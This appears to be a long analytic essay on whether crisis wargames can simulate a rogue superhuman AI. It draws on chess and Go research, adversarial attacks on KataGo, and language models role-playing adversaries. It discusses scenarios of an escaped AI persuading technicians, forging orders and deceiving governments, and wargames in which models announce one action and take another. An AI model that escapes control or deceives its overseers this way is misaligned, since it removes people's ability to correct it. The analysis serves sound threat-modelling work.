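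Blue can do slightly better by tossing a coin between A and B after the AI has committed to an attack. Blue's average result is then (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5 against attack 1 and (6 + 7)/2 = 6.5 against attack 2. A superhuman AI can't exploit this plan by outthinking Blue, because even Blue doesn't know how the coin will land.

Now suppose that there is also an attack 3, which Blue left off its list:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst result |
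|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Defence B | 5 | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Defence A now guarantees nothing, and defence B guarantees 4, so Blue should have chosen B. The coin toss no longer helps, since it averages only 2 against attack 3. Blue applied the method correctly to the attacks it had listed, but chose the defence that the missing attack defeats.

The method can therefore work without predicting the opponent's move, but it needs a full list of the moves the opponent could make. In a rich domain nobody has such a list, and by Schelling's theorem Blue can't complete one by thinking harder, because it can't list moves that would never occur to it. A weaker player who can't foresee a stronger one's move may also fail to list it.

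Careful planners have missed attacks by human opponents too. In the 1920s and 1930s, the Naval War College ran more than 100 games exploring a possible war with Japan. Admiral Chester Nimitz later said that nothing in the actual war had come as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks, according to Breaking Defense. His remark supports both sides, because the games covered nearly everything but missed a tactic that requires no superhuman intelligence.

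Even when the list of attacks is complete, the numbers in the table can be wrong. Blue probably estimated that defence A would give it 6 against attack 2 by imagining people carrying out the attack. If a superhuman AI carried it out well enough to reduce that result to 3, A would guarantee only 3, B would still guarantee 5, and the choice would again reverse. For example, every player may list a forged order as a possible attack, but a perfect forgery may need a different defence from a clumsy one.

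Adding more attacks to the list helps, and crisis games are one way to find them. Planners can also ask language models for suggestions, though *Position* (Matlin, 2026) lists "failure of strategic imagination" among the ways such models go wrong in wargames.

Another approach is to choose measures that depend less on the list of attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster however AI develops, and on keeping its long-term options open. Backup systems for water and power fit this advice because they are useful even after an attack that nobody listed, provided the attack doesn't destroy the backups too.

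Planners can sometimes make a complete list by listing the routes in and out instead of the possible attacks. There may be millions of ways to break into a computer through its network cable, too many to list, but cutting the cable stops them all. If an AI runs in a building with three cables and one door, Blue can list those four routes with some confidence, though it may still overlook a fifth, such as a technician's telephone. Blue also has to let some people talk to the AI for it to be useful, and it can't list everything the AI might persuade them to do.

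## What chess and Go show about the moves a weaker player misses

Anyone who knows the rules of chess can list every legal move in a position, usually 30 to 40, and programs far stronger than any human can evaluate each one. Researchers can therefore measure how often a weaker player finds the stronger player's move, and how much worse their position becomes when they miss it. Designers of crisis games have to guess at both, because nobody can list everything a rogue AI might say to a technician.

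### Matching a strong program's choices

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, compared the moves of tournament players with the first choice of Rybka 3, the strongest chess program of the late 2000s. They left out the first eight turns of each game and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. These are some of their results for games played between 2006 and 2009:

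| Players' rating | Moves that matched the program's first choice | Average error per move, in pawns |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 2300 | 50.3% | 0.088 |
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 |

A player rated 1600 is an ordinary club player, and one rated 2700 is among the best in the world. By the Elo formula, the club player would score about one point in 560 games against the top player. Yet the club player finds the program's move only 13 percentage points less often than the top player does.

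How often a player's moves match an engine's is a poor measure of strength, because many positions have several good moves and choosing a different one does little or no harm. Regan and Haworth put Rybka's strength, at the setting they used, at about 2650 to 2700, so the best human players were roughly its equals. They still chose a different move from Rybka's 44% of the time.

The average error separates the players better. Over 34 moves, about as many as such studies analyse for each player in a game, the club player's errors add up to about 4.7 pawns and the top player's to about 1.9. Regan and Haworth give an error less weight when one side is already well ahead. Some of the top player's "errors" may be better than the program's choice, since the program was no stronger than the player.

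The pattern seems to continue above human level. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014) used the same statistical model to project how often players of different strengths would choose the same move as Rybka in positions from games between computers. A grandmaster rated 2500 would do so 50.0% of the time, and a player rated 3050, well above any human, would do so 59.5% of the time. The grandmaster would score about four points in a hundred games against that player.

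How often a player agrees with a program also depends on the position. Regan and colleagues found that people who played tournaments with the help of programs steered their games towards positions with fewer reasonable moves. The researchers project that the same grandmaster would agree with Rybka 54.5% of the time in those positions. Similarly, a person playing the AI in a crisis game is more likely to choose as a superhuman AI would when the scenario leaves only one sensible option.

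### One ply deeper

Chess programs search one ply ahead (a ply is a move by one side), then two, then three, and record the best move after each stage. The shallower search acts as a slightly weaker player in the same position, so researchers can count how often the deeper search picks a different move.

Hyatt and Newborn (1997) measured how often the program Crafty changed its chosen move as it searched deeper in 347 positions, and concluded that programs would keep improving significantly with depth. Heinz (1999) repeated the experiment with his own program, DarkThought. For both programs, each extra ply between 11 and 14 still changed the chosen move in about 16% of searches. Heinz saw no clear sign that the changes were dying out, though they became rarer with depth in later runs of Crafty to 20 plies.

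At shallower depths, an extra ply of search changes the program's choice of move more often. In Heinz's *Experimental Results for the Opening Positions*, moving to a depth of six, eight or nine plies changed DarkThought's choice in about 25% of positions. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* recounts an experiment by Ken Thompson in which his program Belle gained about 200 rating points for each extra ply at single-digit depths. By the Elo formula, a program searching one ply less would score only 0.24 points per game against the deeper one. Together, these figures suggest that a player who agrees with a stronger one on about 75% of moves may still score only about a quarter of the available points. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different programs and Heinz's cover only openings.

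Many changes of move are harmless. *Experimental Results*, Heinz's description of the experiment, explains that a program often switches back and forth between a few good moves with nearly equal scores. He therefore also counted "fresh" moves, which no shallower search of that position had preferred. Fresh moves made up 30% to 50% of the changes, even at the greatest depths.

If one extra ply changes the move in 16% of searches and 30% to 50% of those changes are fresh, it produces a fresh move in about 5% to 8% of positions, or two or three times in a 40-move game. On those moves, a list of every move the weaker searches had favoured would not include the stronger search's choice. Someone playing the AI in a crisis game could have the same problem even if they choose carefully from a shortlist of plans, although these experiments don't show how many of the fresh moves would have changed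 the result.

### What one good move is worth

An experiment on cheating comes closer to answering that. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, set two copies of the chess program Stockfish to play at a rating of 1500. A third copy, rated 3190, watched the game and could replace a few of White's moves with its own. Each result is an average over a million games:

| Help for White | White's average score |
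|---|---|
| None | 0.515 |
| One strong move at a random point | 0.512 |
| Five strong moves at random points | 0.585 |
| One strong move at a well-chosen point | 0.705 |
| Two strong moves at well-chosen points | 0.822 |
| Up to four at well-chosen points, by a simpler method | 0.907 |

One strong move at the right point helped White far more than five strong moves at random points, and one at a random point made no difference. If the strong program had played every move for White, it would have scored almost 1. One strong move at the right point therefore achieves about 39% of the possible gain, two achieve 63%, and four achieve 81%.

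These shares are so large partly because the opponent is weak, so a small advantage is often enough to beat it. One well-chosen move is worth about 140 rating points, two about 255 and four about 385, while the gap between the two settings is 1,690. A few moves therefore account for most of the difference in results against a weak opponent, but only about a quarter of the difference in strength. White would need more well-chosen moves against a stronger opponent.

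People also waste more of their advantages than programs do. Keren compared the program's games with those of human players rated about 1500, and estimates that one well-chosen move would raise a human's score to about 0.63.

In human games, large mistakes are also concentrated in a few moves. In the tournaments that Regan and colleagues studied, players made large mistakes on nearly 4% of their moves, or one or two per player per game. Chabris and Hearst found a much lower rate for grandmasters, presumably because they counted only worse mistakes. In positions with the same computer evaluation, people score 2% to 3% less when it is their turn than when it is their opponent's, because the player to move has the first chance to blunder. Games between computers don't show this effect.

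The strong program behind Keren's result chose when to step in by estimating how much its move would improve the game's outcome, and waited if it expected a better opportunity later. An amateur has no such estimate and may not notice that the game is at a turning point, so they can't use Keren's result to save effort for the moves that matter.

### Programs that imitate weaker players

Vinge's principle leaves open whether a stronger player can predict a weaker one. Weakening a superhuman chess program isn't enough to make it play like an amateur.

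*Aligning superhuman AI with human behaviour* (2020) summarises an experiment in which researchers limited how far the chess program Stockfish could search until it was about as strong as the human players. Stockfish then matched their moves less often than before. Versions of another program, Leela, matched at most 46% of human moves, and the rate differed little between strong and weak players.

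The Maia programs do better because their makers trained them on human games. The original Maia, from 2020, was a set of nine models, each for players of a different strength, and Maia-2 combined all the levels in one model. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest version, Maia-3, on 884,049 positions from fast online games. Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of the moves people played, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original. *Matilda* (2026), published a month later, calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves.

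Even a perfect predictor of amateurs' moves would fall well short of 100% accuracy. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that amateurs' choices are partly random, and that the same player won't always make the same move in the same position.

Maia's success depended on an enormous number of examples. A superhuman AI would also need records of the officials it faced, or of similar people, to predict their decisions well, because its general ability wouldn't fully replace that information. Those records exist, but a person playing the role of a superhuman AI has no examples of one to study.

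A program that imitates a weak player may keep the skill it isn't using. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to imitate a weak player and finds the best move when set to imitate a strong one. They could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, in the model's internal state about 96% of the time, with almost no difference between the weak and strong settings.

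They then retrained only the model's last layer, which turns that internal state into a choice of move. At the weakest settings, this raised the proportion of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. The training used moves that Maia-2 already found at its highest setting, so it recovered existing skill rather than adding new skill. This is roughly what one would expect from Vinge's principle, since a player can play below its ability but not above it.

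### Move 37

The most famous move that human experts missed comes from Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation. AlphaGo placed its stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board on move 37 of the second game. Go players generally believed that such a move, so early in the game, gave the opponent too much territory along the edge.

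David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, later said that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. That estimate came from a part of the program trained on human games. AlphaGo played the move anyway because its search of possible continuations favoured it.

Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, couldn't tell at first whether the move was good, and his co-host thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, said no human would play it, but soon afterwards called it beautiful. AlphaGo won the game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, note that people still discuss the move as an example of knowledge that only a machine had.

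A human stand-in for AlphaGo would almost certainly not have played move 37. If one had, an adjudicator of Redmond's strength might have ruled it an error, so a crisis game can miss a brilliant move even after somebody proposes it. But the move is little evidence of how much such omissions affect the outcome, because AlphaGo won four of the five games and might well have won this one without it.

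In the fourth game, AlphaGo also gave Lee's move 78 about a one in 10,000 chance of being played. It played badly after that move, and Lee won. A weaker player can therefore occasionally win by making a move that a stronger one fails to foresee.

### Ideas that people could learn but had not found

Experts can learn some of the moves they miss once somebody shows them. Schut and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, using AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

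Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal state for patterns that corresponded to its plans. They kept a pattern only if it contained information missing from human games and another AI program could learn the idea and use it. They then picked chess positions that illustrated each idea and gave them to four of the world's leading grandmasters. The grandmasters tried some positions unaided, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried more positions based on the same ideas.

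In one position, most players would capture on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to its first row to regroup the pieces on the other side, and by its calculations only this plan keeps the advantage. Schut and colleagues suggest that people develop fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero never did.

All four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its examples. With so few players, and only a before-and-after comparison, some of the improvement could be due to practice. A more important limitation is that the researchers discarded ideas that another program couldn't learn, so the study shows that people could learn some of AlphaZero's strength, but not how much.

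An older case shows the same thing with only four pieces on the board. Players had long believed that a king and rook defending against a king and queen had to stay close together. Thompson calculated perfect play for this ending, and his tables showed that the rook could often move away from its king safely and that the defender could hold out for up to 31 moves. According to Regan, the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win the ending against the computer in 1978 and failed. After extensive study, he tried again and succeeded on the fiftieth move, the last one the rules allowed.

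Browne and the four grandmasters had a stronger player to learn from. Officials can't learn this way from a superhuman AI, because nobody has built one, but they could prepare by studying the unexpected methods of today's systems and practising against them. This would help with ideas that people have overlooked, but not with ideas that they couldn't follow even after seeing them.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

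KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat it. The second program won more than 97% of their games, even though it did not play Go well. It let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounded the ring, and KataGo failed to respond to the threat until it was too late.

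The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs that the attacker had never played. People could copy it without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program this way.

Wang and colleagues found that training KataGo against the attack did not remove the weakness. In 2024 some of the same researchers tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

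A rating can't represent this kind of weakness. The Elo formula would give Pelrine almost no chance against KataGo, which is stronger on average but loses to certain opponents in certain kinds of positions.

This also weakens the lower-bound argument, which assumes that the real AI could use any plan its stand-in thought of. Many amateurs would have seen that the ring was in danger. If a person plays the role of a superhuman AI in a crisis game and avoids a mistake that the AI would have made, the game can make the AI look harder to stop than it is.

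But officials could not count on finding such a mistake in time. The attackers found the ring by training against a fixed copy of KataGo over a very large number of games. A developer might be able to attack a stored copy of its own AI in the same way, but once an AI has escaped, the people chasing it may get only one attempt.

### Where a crisis differs from a board game

A weak chess player may choose the best move by luck or for a bad reason, but a player in an open crisis game has to think of a plan before choosing it. The match rates of 43% to 56% in Regan and Haworth's study could therefore be much higher than a stand-in would achieve in such a game. Language models that play chess also have the advantage of a fixed list of moves.

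As Regan points out, chess has no hidden cards or dice, and every position is a win, a draw or a loss with best play. In a crisis, a good plan can fail because a guard happens to change shifts early. Such accidents make the better player's advantage less reliable in any single crisis. Hidden information could have the opposite effect, since an AI that deceives people well has much more to gain where they can't see what it is doing. We can't tell from chess which effect is larger.

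AlphaGo's opponents also knew its goal, and the game was zero-sum. In a crisis, officials may not know the AI's goal, and both sides may prefer some outcomes to a fight.

The largest difference between chess and a real crisis may be the scoring. AlphaZero could play against itself as often as its makers liked, because it could determine the winner immediately from the rules. An AI planning to deceive a government has no exact rules for how that government will react, so it can't practise in the same way. It may therefore be less superhuman at deception than at chess.

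Researchers have the same difficulty when they try to measure the missed moves. Keren could replay a game a million times with one move changed, but nobody can replay a crisis to find out how much a better decision on the third day would have helped. Still, a few decisions plausibly matter most in a crisis, as they do in chess. If so, a designer could pause the game at those points and give the AI player more time and expert help. But the designer would have to identify those points without a stronger player's help, and might choose the wrong ones.

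## Whether a language model can play an adversary more capable than itself

A designer who can't find a stronger human to play the AI can try a language model. Language models work quickly and can draw on information about almost every subject, and the best ones now outperform experts at some tasks. But the AI in a crisis game is usually much more capable than any existing model, so the model would have to play above its own ability.

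### Predicting a writer and being one

Developers first train a language model to predict text. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. People wrote nearly all of this text, so one might expect the model to become at best as capable as they are.

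*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting a writer can take more ability than the writer has. It imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. To write one line, a person can pick 1009 and 1013 and multiply them to get 1,022,117. A predictor gets the product first and has to find the factors, which means testing 169 primes if it tries them in order. With much longer primes, multiplying is still easy but factoring becomes far harder.

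Ordinary text contains milder versions of the same problem. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model has to predict the outcome of the experiment, whereas the scientists only had to report it. A writer may spend days polishing a paragraph that the model has to predict immediately. Yudkowsky adds that predicting somebody's mistakes differs from making them. An actress who knew a man well enough to guess his errors could play him convincingly without being as error-prone herself.

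Some readers accepted that training keeps rewarding improvement past the human level, but disputed Yudkowsky's claim that the model's task is harder than being a human. One pointed out that being human has no ceiling either, since cleverer people do better at it. More importantly for crisis games, another reader argued that the best possible score on a task reveals little about the score a particular system will reach. A task can reward superhuman ability without producing it, just as a factoring exam with a million questions doesn't turn the people who take it into great mathematicians.

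Even if learning to predict text gives a model some abilities that no writer had, the model may not use them when it plays a superhuman AI, because no superhuman strategist wrote any of the training text. If a prompt reads, "The superintelligence's plan was as follows," the most likely continuation, based on what people have published, is what a novelist or a worried blogger would write. An accurate predictor would therefore produce a human's idea of a superhuman plan, including the human's mistakes.

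### Stronger than every player it learned from

A chess experiment shows that a model can still end up stronger than everyone it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small language models to predict the next character in written records of online games. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and the third from players up to 1500. The models were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

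The researchers then played each model against Stockfish at three weak settings, 100 games at each. A model lost the game if it failed five times in a row to produce a legal move. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. By the Elo formula, a 500-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.95, so the 1000 model would have beaten even the best players in its training data nearly every time.

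The gain depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the model plays each move as often as it expects a human to play it. At lower temperatures it favours the likelier moves, and near zero it always plays the likeliest. If the model gives a move probability p, then at temperature t

chance of playing the move is proportional to p^(1/t)

Suppose players find the best move in some position 40% of the time, and otherwise choose each of six bad moves equally often. At temperature 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time too. At temperature 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, and near zero it almost always does.

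Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that at temperature 1 a model can't outperform the best player it learned from, because its moves are a random mixture of all the players' moves and its average result is the average of theirs. Near temperature zero, the model in effect plays the move that wins a vote among the players, which can do far better than any one of them. For example, if ten players each know the best move in a different one of ten types of position and guess among 20 legal moves in the others, each finds the best move 14.5% of the time. But in every position one player knows the best move and the other nine guess, so the best move gets 14.5% of the vote on average, any other gets 4.5%, and the model is right every time.

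Most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a few moves. The lower temperature raised the weakest model's chance of winning by about two percentage points in an average position, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the experiment in which a weak chess program gained more from one well-timed strong move than from five strong moves at random points.

The third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not play better than they did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the gap between 1500 and 2000 is not just random mistakes. They also found that the stronger players' moves varied less in common positions, which leaves fewer random mistakes for a majority vote to remove. If 60% of players make the same mistake in a position, taking the majority's move repeats that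 mistake every time.

Voting can only choose among moves that someone in the training data would have made. Zhang and colleagues warn that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts can't. A language model that plays the AI in a crisis game may therefore make fewer mistakes than the people whose plans it learned from, but still miss everything that all of them missed.

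*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes two further ways a model can outperform the people it learns from. It can learn whom to believe on each subject, if people write more about what they know than about what they don't. It can also combine knowledge that is spread across different people, as a cryptographer and a lawyer might do together to decide whether an embargo on an algorithm is legal.

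The researchers tested these ideas by having simulated experts write up facts about fictional people and places, then training a small model on the texts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model still got more than 80% right. To test whether the model could combine knowledge from different experts, they asked questions that needed two facts, one known only to one expert and the other only to another.

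Combining knowledge is probably the most useful of these abilities for an AI player. An engineer might know how a data centre's cooling works and a security guard might know when the contractors arrive, but perhaps nobody at the table knows both. A model with both pieces of information could propose an attack that would surprise everyone there. People would still understand each part of the attack, so a team with the right dozen experts might also have thought of it.

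### Training by reward

After training a model to predict text, developers usually train it further by having it attempt problems while a program scores its answers. This training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) explains that the program can check only the final answer and its format, so the model can reach the answer by any method. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained this way, learned to check and reconsider its own work. It did better on complex reasoning than comparable models that had only imitated worked examples.

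Reinforcement learning is not inherently limited to human ability, as AlphaZero's new ideas in chess showed, but a model can learn only from the successes it happens to have. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes a model's chance of solving a problem on the first attempt from its chance of solving it at least once in a great many attempts. The standard method often raises only the first, making the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, and it sometimes lowers the second.

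If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes 64 attempts in a round of training, the chance of at least one success to learn from is

1 − 0.999^64 ≈ 0.06

If the model would never solve the problem, the chance is zero however long the training lasts, and these are the problems that call for new ideas. According to the paper's title, a curriculum, which usually progresses from easier problems to harder ones, can take a model beyond this boundary. A version of Claude produced Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so a language model can evidently discover things that nobody has written down.

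No program can check a plan in a crisis game the way Lean checks a proof. A developer who wanted to train an AI player by reward could use the adjudicator's rulings as the score, but the model would then learn to produce plans that adjudicators approve. If the adjudicator overestimates how well forged orders work, the model will forge more orders. After a thousand games, it might win almost every time without getting any better at deceiving a real general.

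### Telling a model that it is a genius

The easiest way to get a stronger AI player would be to begin the prompt with "You are a superintelligence." The closest evidence on whether this could work comes from studies that compare a model's answers with and without an assigned expert role, such as cardiologist or economist.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 sets of questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. Expert roles usually made no significant difference or helped a little. The best case was a Llama model that improved on 37% of the tasks when it played an expert in a fairly narrow field. A Gemma model given even narrower specialisms got worse on 22% of the tasks, twice as many as it improved on. Irrelevant details sometimes affected scores more than expertise did, and telling a model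 its name or favourite colour could lower its score by almost 30 percentage points.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found a clearer loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a brief description of an expert and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small model had to give the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice. Without a role, it correctly answered 35/36. Given the role of a mathematics expert, it counted nine ways of rolling less than 3, although there is only one. Expert roles did improve the format and tone of answers and helped with some tasks, such as extracting information from a text.

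Results on open-ended questions are similar. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 such questions and had another model mark the answers out of five. Giving GPT-4o mini a well-chosen expert role raised the average mark for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered the mark for clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy hardly changed, and the overall average was 4.39 without a role and 4.38 with one.

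The newest study covers more recent models. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took requests in which real users had assigned a chatbot a role, and ran each request with and without the role. They added rules that a program could check, such as a ban on commas, and a language model judged the rest. These are the changes that the role produced in five of the eight models, in percentage points of each scale:

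| Model | Obeying the added rules | Expert depth | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 | +4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 | +1.6 |
| Qwen3.5, largest version | −28.9 | +19.3 | +9.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

All eight models broke the added rules much more often when they were playing a role. The gains in depth ranged from about 20 points for the Qwen models to none for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

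A role can evidently bring out knowledge that a model has but wouldn't otherwise show. An extreme case is the chess program Maia-2, which could find the best move but blunders when set to imitate a weak player. If a model normally writes for an average reader, an expert role may improve its answers. But the role doesn't add knowledge, so it won't help a model that already answers as well as it can. Telling such a model that it is a superintelligence should therefore not make it one, though it may well change its style.

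The change of style could distort a crisis game. An adjudicator may give a plan full of technical terms and confident detail a 60% chance of success, but give the same plan in plain words only 30%. The AI would then win more often without playing any better. A model that overplays its role may also break the scenario's rules, for instance by using computers that the AI doesn't control.

### Models as human leaders

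Researchers have used language models as players in several wargames. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 107 national security experts in 21 teams played a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played the same scenario separately. Each model wrote the discussion for a whole team of six and then chose the team's actions.

The players had 21 possible actions over two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of them about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched the teams on eight. GPT-4 was the more capable model, so its greater ability evidently didn't make it act more like people. In the discussions, the simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to argue. The researchers called this a "farcical harmony".

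Lamparth and colleagues also described every member of a team either as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath. The choice made no statistically significant difference to either model's actions. A designer who told one of these models to play a ruthless AI might therefore have got much the same game as one who asked for a gentle AI. Both models are now several generations old, and a model that plays one character may respond to instructions better than one that writes dialogue for six.

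In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a crisis game in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 defence attachés from NATO countries (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, and the game's five turns covered about a day. The prompt listed Russia's priorities, gave each of its institutions a weight and penalised escalation.

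When Norway tried to board the platform, the chatbot sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage that made Norway look like the aggressor and began covert underwater operations. Some attachés wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the public argument. The attachés and outside experts on Russia found the chatbot's moves coherent, and some attachés said the speed of its replies put them under constant pressure.

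Their main criticism was that the chatbot was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, lost its temper or took a disproportionate risk, all of which they would expect from the Russian leadership. Wolfe blames the penalty for escalation and the model's training on a broad range of text, which tends to produce reasonable, consensus answers. This criticism would matter less if the chatbot were playing an AI, because a superhuman AI need not behave like the Russian leadership.

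The experts also couldn't always tell what the chatbot was working towards, though its moves fitted together from turn to turn. At one point it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no apparent Russian aim. This flaw would be more serious if the chatbot were playing the part of a superhuman strategist, which would presumably be better than people at making each move serve a distant goal.

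### How well models forecast each other

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, 18 against each other and three against copies of themselves. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that Payne had placed on a scale from −95 (complete surrender) to 1000 (all-out nuclear war), with the first use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers.

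Because Payne recorded the forecasts, his study measures directly how well players of roughly similar ability predict each other:

| Model | Average error, in points | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | Wins against other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% | 4 of 12 |

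The better forecasters won more games, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. Some opponents were also harder to forecast than others. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, for example, so its opponents had a harder forecasting task than Gemini did.

A player that usually forecasts its opponent correctly can still lose by being wrong on a decisive turn, and some of the worst errors came on such turns. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's habit of making empty threats might conceal a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. GPT-5.2 then carried out the strike.

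None of these models was clearly more capable than the others, so the study doesn't test Vinge's principle. It does suggest that opponents can be hard to predict for reasons other than ability. GPT-5.2 was mild in games without a deadline and far more aggressive in games with one, and rivals that relied on its mild reputation failed to predict the change.

In all three studies, the models imitated human leaders or their advisers, and none played an AI, let alone one more capable than itself. The model didn't play the AI in Hogan and Brennen's test of Snow Globe either. The wargames are therefore only indirect evidence about how a model would do as the AI player.

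### What a model would change

Speed is the simplest difference between a model and a person playing the adversary. Payne's three models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning over 329 turns. By his count, that is three times as many as President Kennedy's advisers spoke in 43 hours of recorded meetings during the Cuban missile crisis. In a half-hour turn, a model can write many more steps of a plan than a person.

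A designer can also run many copies. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of thinking of a particular attack, the chance that at least one of a thousand copies does is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

This assumes that the copies' ideas are independent, which is even less realistic for copies than for people. The copies all had the same training, so they will tend to miss the same attacks, and a thousand of them may do little better than ten. Using models from several developers should help, for the same reason that a vote among varied chess players works better than one among similar players. Somebody would still have to pick out the one brilliant plan from the thousand.

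Models may also be reluctant to play a hostile part. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and often to prefer cautious answers, partly by having people rate their responses. When GPT-5.2 played other models without a deadline in Payne's games, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four times. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight, but it still described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".

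Payne concludes that training gave the model a high threshold for violence, not an absolute ban. This is plausible, but he had no version of GPT-5.2 without the training to compare it with, and the games with deadlines also used different scenarios from those without. The model's caution did not extend to making concessions. In all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

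A reluctant AI player would make a crisis game too mild, a problem separate from Vinge's principle. The model might be able to plan the sabotage of a power station but send a strongly worded message instead. The wording of the prompt can increase this reluctance. When Hu and colleagues told a model to act as a safety monitor, it refused 71% of requests in a test of attempts to get round its safeguards, up from 53%. A designer could check for reluctance by asking the model to rank several plans it need not carry out, then seeing whether it plays the one it ranked highest.

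The reluctance might also be realistic, since a future AI may well come from the same developers, go through similar training, and could hesitate for the same reasons. But a scenario about a misaligned AI usually assumes that this training failed, so a model whose training worked is a poor choice to play it.

Habits a model learns from books are harder to remove. Payne says some of Gemini's comments on the value of seeming unpredictable could have come from Schelling's writings, and the model may well have learned the idea there. A model playing a rogue AI has novels, films and essays about AI risk to draw on instead. It might announce itself to the world or try to seize the power grid because such characters do. Human players have the same habit, so replacing them with a model wouldn't necessarily correct it.

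A model has one advantage over any human player because it may share some of a future AI's weaknesses. A person playing KataGo's part would probably have noticed the threat that beat it. If future AIs inherit odd blind spots from current models, a model is more likely than a person to reproduce them.

### Where models are already better than people

Current models are ahead of human experts in some abilities that a crisis might involve, but not obviously in others. The clearest case is mathematics, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed. Models also know more subjects than any one person and write far faster. In hacking, OpenAI's latest models are at least serious rivals to human professionals, having broken into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network without help. The wargame studies don't show a similar lead in strategy or in deceiving officials,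 although the models they tested are well behind the best of December 2026.

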